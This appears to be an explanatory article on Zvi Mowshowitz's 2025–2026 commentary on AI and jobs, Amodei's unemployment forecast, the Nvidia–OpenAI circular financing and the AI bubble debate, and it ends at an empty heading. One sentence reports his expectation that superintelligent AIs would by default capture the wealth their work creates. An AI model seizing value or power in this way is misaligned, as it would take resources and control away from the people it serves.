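# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and jobs, data-center spending and the bubble debate in 2025

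## The weekly roundups and the economic arguments they followed

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. Since February 2023 he has written a long post nearly every week on recent events in artificial intelligence, numbering them from AI #1. These roundups cover new models, safety research, law and politics. They also follow economic disputes about AI, three of which became prominent in 2025: whether AI would destroy white-collar jobs, especially entry-level ones; whether data-center spending depended on deals in which suppliers funded their own customers; and whether the AI industry was a financial bubble.

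Mowshowitz came to these questions from outside both economics and AI research. In *Bet on it*, an interview on the Complex Systems podcast, host Patrick McKenzie describes Mowshowitz's earlier work in the card game Magic: The Gathering, professional gambling and equities trading, followed by public writing about Covid. In the first roundup, *AI #1*, Mowshowitz called himself an amateur "the same way I am one everywhere else" and warned that the need to publish quickly limited how much expert criticism he could gather beforehand. Both points matter when using the roundups as evidence. He mostly comments on other people's studies, announcements and arguments within days of their appearance, so the roundups provide a dated record of his reactions but only a second-hand source for the underlying numbers.

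### How a roundup is built

Each issue opens with a short introduction and a table of contents, in which a joking phrase or sentence follows each heading. Mowshowitz set out the order of the roundups in *AI #3*, from March 2023. The contents and summary come first, followed by current developments, then the danger that AI destroys everything of value, and finally a page of jokes called "The Lighter Side". The 2025 issues roughly follow this order, and most of their economic material is among the current developments.

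Most entries quote someone and then give Mowshowitz's reply. The quotation starts with the speaker's name and a colon, and it can run for several paragraphs. The newsletter indents quoted passages, but a plain-text copy loses the indentation, which makes it easy to credit him with somebody else's claim.

Mowshowitz's own views can appear close to those of the people he quotes, and the sentence just before a quotation is often the best guide to what he thinks of it. In *AI #117*, on May 22, 2025, he reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had disowned a student's paper on AI and scientific productivity, saying it had no confidence in the data. Cremieux, a pseudonymous commentator he quoted, said the paper was "entirely made up." Mowshowitz himself wrote that there was no evidence the paper's central claim was either true or false, and reminded readers to undo whatever change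 of mind the paper had caused. But he introduced Cremieux's line as the university's message put into English, which amounts to agreeing with it.

Mowshowitz's punctuation and irony can both mislead readers. He puts single quotation marks around paraphrases and imagined speech as well as real quotations, so a quoted phrase may be something no one said. In the May issue, for example, he took a story that ChatGPT helps students feign attention deficit disorder, rewrote it in more accurate terms, and put his own version in single quotes. He also tends not to signal irony. In *AI #165*, from April 2026, he mentioned a result in which AI agents had outperformed human economists at working out cause and effect from data. He then told the economists not to worry, because there would be more jobs and "your real wages won't go down". He was giving economists their own standard reply to fears of automation,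 a view he does not hold.

### The economic headings

*AI #139*, the issue of October 23, 2025, appeared in the middle of the bubble argument. Mowshowitz listed 28 headings in it. The eleventh is "They Took Our Jobs", with a description that treats taking all the jobs as both a problem and an opportunity. The sixteenth, "Show Me the Money", covers fundraising, acquisitions and investment, and its description reads "Too much investment, or not nearly enough?" Part of the economic argument falls outside these two headings. "Quiet Speculations", where he collects forecasts, included the data-center buildout that week, and the introduction referred readers to a separate post, "Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble".

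The section title "They Took Our Jobs", a catchphrase from *South Park*, dates from the first roundup, *AI #1*, where it was the twelfth of twenty headings and had an exclamation mark. Two weeks later Mowshowitz used the section to answer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued that AI cannot cause unemployment. Andreessen reasoned that technology lowers prices in lightly regulated industries, while prices rise in heavily regulated ones such as health care and education. The regulated industries therefore make up a growing share of the economy, and regulation in effect bans AI there. Mowshowitz accepted that regulation has a large effect but thought the argument went too far, since it implied that nothing could ever lower costs in those industries. He offered a simpler reason for calm, which was that people would pay for many more jobs to be done if enough good workers were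 available at the right price, and a society made richer by AI could afford to fill those jobs.

By May 2025 the typical entry under the heading was a new study with some arithmetic. *AI #117*, for example, covers a paper by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which AI let accountants move 8.5% of their time from data entry to more valuable tasks, while weekly client support rose by 55%. Mowshowitz concluded that most jobs contain a large block of routine upkeep, and that a small saving there can produce a large gain in the work that matters. If an accountant spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on data entry and 10 on clients, making data entry take 10% less time frees three hours, which increases client work by 30%. He also noticed that the accountants seemed to be giving their clients more support instead of taking on more clients, and he expected cost-cutting to absorb more of the gain in the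 long run. He wrote that the AI still needed an expert to catch its errors, but he did not expect that to last.

"Show Me the Money" is harder to date. In March 2023, Mowshowitz covered finance under "Market Perspectives", which included an estimate that generative-AI startups were worth a combined $48 billion, six times the 2020 figure. In *AI #99*, published on January 16, 2025, "Quiet Speculations" comes directly after "In Other AI News". By May 22, "Show Me the Money" appeared between them, and its main item was OpenAI's purchase of designer Jony Ive's device company. However, Mowshowitz omits headings in weeks when he has nothing to put under them, so he may have first used this one earlier.

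The third heading, a play on the witches' chant in *Macbeth*, began as the title of the October 2025 post but does not appear in that week's contents. By April 2026 it had become a section of the roundup, directly after "Show Me the Money". In *AI #165*, its description is a question about what happens if demand halves.

### Four terms from finance

Capital spending, or "capex", is the money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. A firm that buys $10 billion of chips and pays $1 billion in salaries has capital spending of $10 billion.

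The firm subtracts that $10 billion from its profit gradually, over the years in which it expects the chips to be useful. This is called depreciation. If the firm expects them to last five years, they reduce profit by $2 billion a year. The company estimates the number of years itself, and overestimating it makes profits look better. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post by David Rosenthal, an early Nvidia employee, illustrates this with Bitcoin mining machines. Newer, more efficient models made a machine uneconomic after about 16 months, yet the miners' accounts spread its cost evenly over five years. For a $4,800 machine, the accounts would show a cost of $80 a month when the realistic figure was $300. After 16 months they would still value the machine at $3,520, although its useful life was over. Rosenthal saw the same problem in AI.

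The forward price-to-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. A share at $150 with expected profit of $5 has a ratio of 30. If analysts raise their forecast to $10 and the price stays at $150, the ratio drops to 15, so a share can look cheap just because the forecast is optimistic.

Net present value is what expected future cash is worth today, after discounting for time and risk and, when someone is judging an investment, after subtracting its cost. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. In general, the present value of a series of yearly payments *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, at discount rate *r*, is

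*C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + …

A net present value calculation counts an uncertain payment at its average. For example, a $100 stake might have a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,500 next year and otherwise pay nothing. The average payment is $150, which is worth about $136 today at a 10% discount rate, so the net present value is about $36. The stake is worth buying at that rate even though the buyer loses everything nine times out of ten. A price therefore isn't necessarily too high just because the buyer will probably lose money.

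### His outlook on AI

Mowshowitz believes it is a practical possibility that AI could kill everyone. In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. He summarized the signatories' view in *AI #139* as being that people should not build AI that would far exceed human abilities "under anything like present conditions".

In his economic comments, Mowshowitz said more about the order of events than about dates. In the May issue, he agreed that AI would raise health care costs in the near term, partly because patients who learn from it that they need treatment will go and get it. He expected much better productivity in the medium term and radical improvements in the long term, "or we won't need any health care", a dry reference to extinction. He also put little weight on attempts to measure how far AI was from general intelligence. When a large group led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks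 proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence under which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%, he included it with the week's benchmarks and advised against taking the details too seriously.

Mowshowitz objects most to forecasts in which AI improves up to a point and then stops. The economist Tyler Cowen had advised parents to help their children develop initiative, charisma and networks, because AI is best at the kind of work that earns good grades. Mowshowitz replied that Cowen was assuming AI would take over the skills it could already replace while the rest of life stayed the same. He found it hard to picture such a world being stable.

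He therefore answers many economic questions twice, once for a world in which AI remains a fairly ordinary technology and once for the world he expects. He did not spell out the difference until April 2026, in a response to the philosopher Seth Lazar. Lazar had argued that "AI is a normal technology" could mean either that AI resembles earlier technologies in its properties or that society will absorb it at the usual pace whatever its properties. Mowshowitz called the first claim plainly false. He thought the second was also false, but conceded that the question was open and said he would be happy to be wrong.

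The distinction matters for investors as well as workers. On his account, AI could transform the economy and still pay its shareholders badly. In the same issue he wrote that, without superintelligence, competition would probably leave the AI companies with only a small part of the wealth their products create. If they did build superintelligence, he expected by default that the AIs themselves would capture the value, although he allowed that the companies or a few individuals might take everything.

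### The arguments of 2025 in order

The argument over jobs intensified first. At the end of May, days after AI #117 appeared, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Attention moved to money in the autumn. In late September the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centers running on Nvidia's chips. The sum was more than twice the combined value of all generative-AI startups given in the March 2023 roundup. In early October OpenAI signed a large purchase agreement with AMD, Nvidia's rival, that could also give OpenAI a stake in AMD. In his October 12 newsletter, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) described both deals as heavily structured and called "bubble" the word of the week.

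Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *'I Believe It's a Bubble'* (2025) had opened with the technology writer George Gilder, who in late 2000 was promising that fiber-optic cable would bring a new economy. The comparison was uncomfortable because the telecommunications boom was already turning into a crash. In an October Bank of America survey of fund managers, cited in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, 54% of investors said AI stocks were in a bubble and 38% said they were not. The post points out that opinion more or less has to be mixed before a bubble bursts. If nearly every investor were convinced that prices were too high, they would sell, and prices would already have fallen. The survey therefore shows how worried investors were, but it cannot settle whether they were right.

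Mowshowitz published a post on the bubble question in the week before October 23. In the roundup that followed, he noted that many subscribers seemed never to have received it by email.

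## Will AI eliminate white-collar and entry-level jobs?

People who argue about AI and jobs often mean different things. Some mean that AI does tasks within a job, as it did for the accountants in Choi and Xie's study, who kept their jobs and spent less time on data entry. Others mean that companies hire fewer people in certain occupations, which can happen without anyone losing a job. The broadest claim is that AI raises unemployment across the economy. Evidence for one claim does little to establish the others, because a firm that saves time on paperwork may take on more clients, and a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may find it elsewhere.

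Dario Amodei made all three claims in May 2025. That year's best-known study of the subject, by Stanford economists, claimed only that employment had fallen for young workers in certain occupations. Mowshowitz agreed that AI was changing tasks, but in mid-2025 he saw no large effect on employment. He expected serious unemployment only once AI could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

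### Amodei's forecast

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on May 28, 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He gave no probability. The professions at risk included technology, finance, law and consulting. One scenario he described combined a cure for cancer and economic growth of 10% a year with a fifth of people out of work.

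The column also describes how this would happen. AI models improve at more and more tasks while the government and the public pay little attention. Then, almost overnight, executives notice how much they could save. They stop creating positions, stop filling vacant ones, and finally replace employees with AI agents, programs that carry out work on their own. Anthropic's data showed that its customers still mainly used AI to help people do their jobs, but Amodei expected use to shift toward full automation, perhaps within a couple of years. The column lists layoffs at Microsoft, which was cutting 6,000 jobs, Walmart (1,500) and CrowdStrike (500). These are weak evidence that the replacement of workers had begun, because the column quotes only CrowdStrike as citing AI.

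Amodei knew that critics would call the warning hype for his own products, and he answered that they should ask what happens if it is true. He suggested a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue, and noted that the tax was against his own financial interest.

For the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs to raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%, it would have to put about 10 million to 27 million more people out of work than in May 2025. That month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 7 million unemployed in a labor force of about 170 million, a rate of 4.2%. In a labor force of that size, a 10% rate would mean about 17 million unemployed, and a 20% rate would mean 34 million.

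The bureau has no category for entry-level white-collar jobs, but its other figures help limit estimates of how much unemployment would rise if half of them disappeared. About 14 million Americans aged 20 to 24 had a job of any kind. Even if all of them had been in entry-level office work, and half had lost their jobs and found nothing else, unemployment would have risen only to about 8%. Management, professional, sales and office occupations employed roughly 100 million people of all ages. If one in five of those jobs was entry-level, losing half of them would put 10 million people out of work and raise unemployment to 10% if none of them found other jobs. Unemployment would reach 20% this way only if more than half of all white-collar jobs were entry-level. The upper part of Amodei's range therefore requires heavy losses among experienced workers too, or a slump in which unemployed people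 cut their spending and cause others to lose their jobs. Axios wrote of tens of millions of jobs.

Later accounts often changed the forecast. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) gives it as half of white-collar jobs and 20% unemployment, omitting "entry-level" and the lower end of the unemployment range. Half of all white-collar jobs would be about 50 million, based on the employment figures above. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) keeps "entry-level" but changes "could" to "will".

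### How Mowshowitz expects jobs to disappear

Six days before the Axios column, Mowshowitz had responded to Scott Lincicome, who asked whether AI might mean more jobs instead of fewer. Mowshowitz agreed that it might, if AI brought only ordinary productivity gains and automated a limited number of jobs. But he objected to treating the record of earlier technologies as conclusive. He suspected that writers who did so were answering a straw man, the claim that mass unemployment was coming very soon. Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, then made something close to that claim, although he allowed up to five years.

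The next roundup, *AI #118*, published on May 29, the day after Amodei's forecast, includes a graph of full-time bank teller employment since 2002. Tellers are a standard example in this debate because their history supports both sides. Cash machines took over much of their work from the 1970s, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers grew for decades. The number fell later, when customers began banking online and needed fewer branches.

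Mowshowitz begins with the part of this history that economists like. In *Zvi's Mic Works!*, an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he told the host, Nathan Labenz, that people who feared the automation of farming correctly predicted the loss of farm jobs but wrongly expected lasting unemployment. He also described the usual economic case for optimism about AI. When work becomes cheaper, people may want so much more of it that employment in the occupation rises, an effect called the Jevons paradox. A richer society also finds new things for people to do. Mowshowitz had made much the same point to Andreessen in 2023.

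Mowshowitz disagrees with the economists about what happens to the new jobs. Suppose AI replaces a paralegal, who retrains to check contracts for an insurer. In earlier waves of automation, the machine that took over the first job could not do the second. He expects AI to be able to do the second job and whatever job the paralegal tries after that, so society would never leave the transition period.

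One objection is that people can keep working even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can earn $50 in drug research or do an hour of bookkeeping worth $20. While computing is scarce, its owner will use it for drug research and leave the bookkeeping to a person. This is a sound argument that better machines don't automatically leave people without work, but it doesn't show that the work will pay well. If new data centers bring the price of that hour of computing down to $2, no employer has reason to pay a bookkeeper much more than $2 for the same work. Minimum wages and unemployment benefits would then affect whether the result was unemployment or very low wages.

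Mowshowitz's argument also depends on how fast the change comes. He told Labenz that people cope much better with change spread over generations than over years or months, and that many could not retrain before AI caught up with them again. Yet in the same interview he said firms had fired few people because replacing a worker is very hard. That difficulty slows the process he fears and gives people more time to adjust. His argument holds only if AI becomes much easier to use in place of workers, as well as more capable.

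The last step concerns jobs that people want a human to do. In July 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was still promising plenty of creative and fulfilling jobs, some of which might look like playing games by today's standards. In *AI #125*, Mowshowitz quoted Daniel Eth, who pointed out that this assumes somebody will want to buy what humans make. People will go on wanting to make things, but without buyers, Eth wrote, the result is closer to "everyone is unemployed but has hobbies they enjoy". Mowshowitz predicted that there would be too little work, all of it in tasks where people care that a human does them.

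It is hard to know how much work that leaves. People already pay to watch human athletes and musicians, and a much richer society might spend a large part of its income on human teachers, nurses and hosts. Mowshowitz had welcomed a version of this in May, writing that if AI made some industries far more productive and left others unchanged, everyone would be much richer and the unchanged industries would still provide jobs. His pessimism depends on AI eventually reaching those industries too, and on there being too little remaining demand for human work to employ everyone.

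Mowshowitz doesn't think owning shares would protect people who can no longer earn a living. When Labenz brought up the popular advice to get rich before a "permanent underclass" forms, he replied that shares are only marks in a database. If people contribute nothing and have no power, he expects them at best to lose their wealth slowly, because private property has a poor record of surviving when someone else holds the power. He was describing what he called a relatively normal world, not the more advanced scenarios that worry him most.

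### Entry-level hiring in 2025

If Mowshowitz is right about how employers think, AI should reduce hiring before it causes layoffs. A firm can keep its existing staff until it is sure the AI works. He told Labenz that a new employee may need two years of training, and that the firm may not need that person by then.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a similar pattern in records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. They compared occupations by their exposure to generative AI. Since the technology came into wide use, workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had seen a 13% relative decline in employment, while more experienced workers in the same occupations had not. The losses came mainly in occupations where AI is more likely to automate work than to assist workers. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the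 relative decline was 16%.

The 13% decline is relative. The economists compared young workers in exposed occupations with young workers in less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. If employment in the less exposed group grows from 100 to 110, a 13% relative decline means that employment in the exposed group falls from 100 to about 96, a loss of only 4%.

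Critics quickly offered other causes, including higher interest rates and excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Allowing for firm-level shocks answers part of this criticism. If higher interest rates make a company cut all its junior staff equally, the comparison within that company doesn't change. But if the company had hired too many programmers and the right number of receptionists, its later cuts to programmers would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors tested for this by leaving out technology firms, and the result held. Excessive hiring by technology companies is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though other industries employ programmers too.

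Brookings contrasts the payroll study with work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less among workers in the more exposed occupations. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Its sample is much smaller than the payroll data, which makes it harder to pick out young people in particular occupations. They also looked at unemployment, while the payroll study looked at employment. A graduate who works in a café after failing to get a programming job reduces employment in programming without adding to unemployment.

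A team from the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole labor market had changed since ChatGPT's release, and compared this with the years when computers and the internet were spreading. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early internet years, and some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT's release. The team found no discernible disruption. This result is easier to reconcile with the Stanford one than the headlines suggested. If 3 million people aged 22 to 25 worked in highly exposed occupations, a 13% shortfall would be 390,000 jobs, or about 0.2% of the labor force. That would be a serious problem for the people affected but would barely show up in national figures.

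According to MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025), employers announced more than 150,000 job cuts in October 2025, the most for any October in over two decades, and about 50,000 of these were attributed to AI. But companies cutting staff for other reasons may prefer to credit AI, since investors tend to like efficiency more than an admission of past mistakes.

In *AI #123*, from July 2025, Mowshowitz agreed with the management scholar Ethan Mollick that there were no signs of a large impact yet. But by the time he spoke to Labenz in early 2026, he thought the statistics showed a consistent pattern, with productivity rising while officials revised employment down month after month. He guessed that AI was adding half a percentage point to one percentage point to economic growth. He argued that excess hiring during the pandemic had become a less plausible excuse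 because several years had passed. He also could not recall any skeptics predicting that companies would blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons, and he thought they had come up with that explanation afterward.

People who make predictions in advance deserve more credit, but their predictions do not show what caused the weak hiring. Mowshowitz acknowledged that tariffs and the aftereffects of Covid made the cause harder to identify, and that the conflict with Iran had since made it harder still. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* accepts that job growth in 2025 was even weaker than it had seemed at the time, and attributes this to a mediocre economy. In *AI #162*, from spring 2026, Mowshowitz was more cautious and described the economic impacts as hard to differentiate.

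### The forecast against the figures of 2026

Amodei repeated his warning in January 2026, in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. By May he was giving more weight to the Jevons paradox, though he still worried about the speed of the change, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reported from an Anthropic event for the financial industry. Altman also softened his line, at a conference in Australia. The computer scientist Cal Newport attributed both the fears and the retreat to the same small group of executives. Others had become bolder, including Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who predicted in February that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

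Some new figures supported the optimists' view. Job openings for software engineers on the recruitment site Indeed were up more than 18% from a year earlier, while openings of all kinds were down 4.3%, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). This is consistent with the Jevons paradox, since AI had advanced further in software than in any other occupation. But the number of openings does not show who gets the jobs. If companies want experienced engineers to supervise AI, openings can rise while graduates still struggle to find work.

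Brynjolfsson's data suggested that young workers were still struggling. He had begun publishing regular updates with the research arm of ADP, which handles pay for roughly one in six American workers. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations persisted in June. "Whatever it is," he told Fortune, "it's not going away," leaving the cause open. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo continued to blame a labor market in which companies were neither hiring nor firing much. The Roosevelt Institute saw early signs that the class of 2026 was having an easier time than the class before it.

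There was still no sign of a general rise in unemployment. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material increase in US unemployment, and he expected none within the following year. Fortune saw a sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. The two can both be right, because Amodei's window runs to 2030, but if McCrory is right about the coming year, the whole increase would have to happen in less than three years. The economist Noah Smith pointed out at Noahpinion that the share of prime-age Americans (25 to 54) with a job was close to its record high. Unlike the unemployment rate, this measure takes into account people who have given up looking for work, but its age range excludes most of the young workers in Brynjolfsson's study.

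These figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by mid-2026. They are weaker evidence against Mowshowitz, who gave no date and expects displaced workers to find other jobs until AI can do those jobs too. Tracking people who lose work to AI would test his view better, by showing whether they find new occupations and how long they keep them.

Amodei's forecast is easier to judge because it has a deadline. Unemployment was 4.2% in May 2025 and would have to more than double to reach even 10% by May 2030. The financial crisis doubled it from 5% to 10% between December 2007 and October 2009. There is still time for Amodei to be right, but AI would have to raise unemployment on a similar scale, and so far it has had little visible effect on the labor market.

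## Data-center spending and circular financing

AI's effect on business investment was much easier to see than its effect on jobs. In September 2025, OpenAI announced two enormous projects in the same week, one with Nvidia and the other with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Critics said Nvidia was paying for its own sales. Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*. He thought the Nvidia deal was good business for both companies, and his objections had little to do with money.

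### The Nvidia and Stargate announcements

Nvidia and OpenAI had only a letter of intent. Under it, OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which would draw roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the systems came into use, starting with $10 billion. The companies planned to switch on the first systems in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the project would take up to 5 million chips, about as many as Nvidia would ship in 2025.

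Stargate is OpenAI's data-center program with Oracle and SoftBank. The partners announced five new sites, which together with the original one in Abilene, Texas, brought their plans to more than $400 billion and 7 gigawatts over three years. OpenAI said it was on track to complete its full commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which meant having plans for that much capacity, since construction would take years.

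Mowshowitz warned that "the deal isn't done" because the companies had not settled the details of the Nvidia investment. Altman admitted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to finance computing power on this scale.

### How the money returns to Nvidia

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Mowshowitz quoted an estimate by New Street Research that OpenAI would spend $35 on Nvidia chips for every $10 Nvidia invested. Over the whole deal, Nvidia would invest $100 billion and OpenAI would spend $350 billion on chips. The other $250 billion would have to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors or lenders.

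The same figures help explain why Mowshowitz considered the deal "a clear win-win agreement". Suppose half of Nvidia's revenue is profit. Supplying $35 of chips then costs Nvidia $17.50, and it has also paid $10 for OpenAI shares. If OpenAI pays for all the chips, Nvidia makes $7.50 in cash even if the shares become worthless. But if OpenAI fails after paying for only half the chips supplied, Nvidia has received $17.50 and spent $27.50, a loss of $10.

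Nvidia might recover some chips after such a failure, because it planned to lease chips to OpenAI instead of selling them all outright. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, saw leasing as a danger for Nvidia, which would have to bear the depreciation and could end up with chips nobody wanted if demand for AI fell.

Critics also thought the arrangement could inflate Nvidia's share price. Andrew Cote, a commentator Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that $1 of cash on Nvidia's balance sheet is worth $1. But if Nvidia invests that dollar and gets it back as revenue, it makes 50 cents of profit at a 50% margin. Investors who value the company at 50 times its profit will count that as $25.

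Mowshowitz replied that people should be careful about multiplying profits by a fixed ratio, but that "the stock market is smarter than that". Investors pay 50 times a company's profit only if they expect the profit to keep growing, and a sale that the company helped pay for gives them less reason to expect this.

The market's reaction supports him. If OpenAI spent $350 billion over five years, Nvidia would earn an extra $35 billion of profit a year at Cote's margin, which would add $1.75 trillion to its market value at a multiple of 50. Nvidia's shares rose about 4.5%, adding a little under $200 billion. Some investors may have expected the sales already, and others may have doubted that the deal would go ahead, but they clearly did not apply Cote's formula to the announcement. One day's trading doesn't show whether Nvidia's shares were already too expensive.

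### Yahoo and the "de facto Ponzi scheme"

Mowshowitz also quoted *What Happened to Yahoo* (2010) by the investor Paul Graham, who worked at Yahoo during the dot-com boom. It describes how investors took Yahoo's growing revenue as a reason to fund internet startups. The startups spent the money on Yahoo advertisements, which raised Yahoo's revenue and encouraged more investment. Graham called this a "de facto Ponzi scheme", a Ponzi scheme being a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money.

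In an earlier essay, *What the Bubble Got Right* (2004), Graham judged that half of Yahoo's earnings were bogus for this reason, though he believed the scheme was unintentional. He once calculated that Yahoo's shares, then trading at about $200, should be priced at $12. They eventually lost 95% of their value.

Mowshowitz accepted that investors should watch for such schemes but wrote that "this is not that". A reader asked in the comments how anyone could know. This is a good question because a deal can benefit both companies and still mislead other people. Yahoo and its advertisers also got what they wanted, but Yahoo's shareholders lost money because they mistook its revenue for evidence of lasting demand.

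A better test is whether people outside the circle eventually pay for the chips. OpenAI had paying customers, and its revenue was about $13 billion when Mowshowitz returned to its finances in *AI #141* in November 2025. But it had committed to spending $1.4 trillion, and by Microsoft's accounting it had lost $11.5 billion in a single quarter. Mowshowitz called the commitments aggressive but expected OpenAI to honor them. He thought it could raise $50 billion a year by selling shares "for quite a while". At that rate it would take 28 years to raise $1.4 trillion, so OpenAI also needed very rapid revenue growth, heavy borrowing or both.

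Until the revenue arrived, investors and lenders would have to supply much of the $25, and some of them would see Nvidia's rising sales as a reason to do so. Graham's description fits that part of the arrangement, but it would no longer fit if OpenAI's customers ended up paying for the chips, as Mowshowitz expected. His answer to the reader therefore depends on a forecast about AI that can't be confirmed from the terms of the deal.

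Nvidia was risking its own money, whereas in Graham's account other investors funded the startups that advertised on Yahoo. Nvidia also depended much less than Yahoo on circular financing. Kahn reported that customers Nvidia had financed seemed to account for a relatively small share of its revenue, but that nobody could measure the share precisely because many of the deals were too small for Nvidia to report individually.

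### Reinvested profits and borrowed money

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quoted, worried about the wider economy. He wrote that the United States was becoming "a leveraged bet on AGI happening" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Nvidia alone made up 7% of the US stock market. Wildeford thought the deals would work well if the boom continued but could unravel quickly if AI was a bubble.

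Mowshowitz answered that Nvidia was making its bet safely, by reinvesting profits instead of borrowing. If shares bought for $100 halve in price, an investor who used only their own money still has $50, while one who borrowed $80 of it owes $30 more than the shares are worth. Mowshowitz expected that if AI valuations collapsed, Nvidia's would fall roughly in proportion and it would "remain a great company".

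Nvidia could afford the investment. Analysts expected it to generate about $165 billion a year in free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, by the end of 2028. Telecommunications suppliers had taken much bigger risks in the dot-com boom. According to Kahn, the five largest equipment makers had extended customers financing worth more than 123% of their combined earnings.

But many of Nvidia's customers did borrow. The data-center company Lambda bought Nvidia chips with loans secured by the chips, then agreed to rent about 10,000 of them back to Nvidia for $1.3 billion over four years. CoreWeave, another data-center company, had spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave and had promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell.

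Nvidia's support also made borrowing cheaper. Data-center startups often paid interest of up to 15%, while large established companies paid 6% to 9%. Nvidia's backing brought OpenAI and CoreWeave closer to the lower rates. On a loan of $10 billion, paying 8% instead of 15% saves $700 million a year. The analyst Jay Goldberg compared the arrangement to parents co-signing a mortgage.

So Mowshowitz's distinction applies to Nvidia but not to the whole chain of companies that buy and rent its chips. If indebted customers failed, Nvidia would lose their orders as well as the value of its shares in them. Its lack of debt might keep it in business but not protect its shareholders. Network equipment makers lost more than 90% of their value in the decade after the dot-com crash, partly because customers defaulted on debts and partly because the industry had installed far more cable and equipment than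 anyone needed. In *AI #141*, Mowshowitz saw no general reason to avoid borrowing for data centers with good expected returns, but he conceded that "borrowing money is how trouble happens".

Nvidia might also suffer if AI succeeded. Another reader of the September post argued that its advantage over rivals lay mostly in software, which an AI capable of replacing software engineers could copy. Such a copy would be a bargain at $1 billion, when Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion. Mowshowitz's view that Nvidia was a safe bet on AI assumes that better AI would not make its chips easier to replace.

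Mowshowitz disclosed that he was "overweight Nvidia", meaning he held more of its stock than an index fund would, and said his only regret was not buying far sooner. His praise for the deal as business therefore matched his financial interest, although someone promoting the stock would be unlikely to make his other comments about the deal.

### Superintelligence and political influence

In the September post, Mowshowitz said the deal's losers were other AI labs, Microsoft and "humanity's chances of survival". He assumed the companies were trying to build superintelligence and thought government policy should take their stated aim seriously. He found it terrifying that the owners of the largest technology fortunes were betting everything on it.

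Mowshowitz quoted several people to show that ordinary profit calculations were not driving the spending. The investor Gavin Baker said the people who control the big technology companies believed they were racing to create a "Digital God". Baker also said that Google co-founder Larry Page had reportedly told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose. Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly was riskier. Mowshowitz used these remarks as evidence of danger to humanity. They should also worry shareholders, since executives who think this way may keep building after the expected returns no longer justify it.

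The spending also undercut an argument Altman had often made, that it was safer to develop AI before the world had a large stock of unused computing power, which would let a new system advance suddenly. OpenAI was now adding to that stock as fast as it could. Mowshowitz's only comment was "Ah, simpler times."

Politically, Mowshowitz worried that a closer partnership with Nvidia would make OpenAI quieter about export controls and the dangers of AI. Nvidia wants to sell as many chips to as many buyers as it can, including in China, while OpenAI benefits from US export controls that hold back Chinese competitors. OpenAI already depended on Nvidia for chips and might avoid saying things that would anger it. Mowshowitz speculated that Nvidia might have made political cooperation part of the deal, or might gain a seat on OpenAI's board, but offered no evidence of either.

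Mowshowitz also gave reasons the deal might help. Nvidia may already have had as much power over OpenAI as it could get, in which case a long-term contract would reduce that power by guaranteeing supplies. The investment might also give Nvidia more to lose from sales that helped OpenAI's Chinese rivals. A $100 billion stake would equal about 2.3% of Nvidia's market value, and he thought that share could soon reach 5% or more.

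Mowshowitz suspected it was no coincidence that Anthropic, which spoke out more on export controls, had found a way to get its computing power without Nvidia. Within two months, he reported in *AI #143* that Anthropic, after "rather conspicuously avoiding" Nvidia, would work with it on design and engineering and had committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Anthropic kept its arrangements with Google and Amazon, so Nvidia had less power over it than over a lab with no alternative.

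### The dispute over a federal backstop

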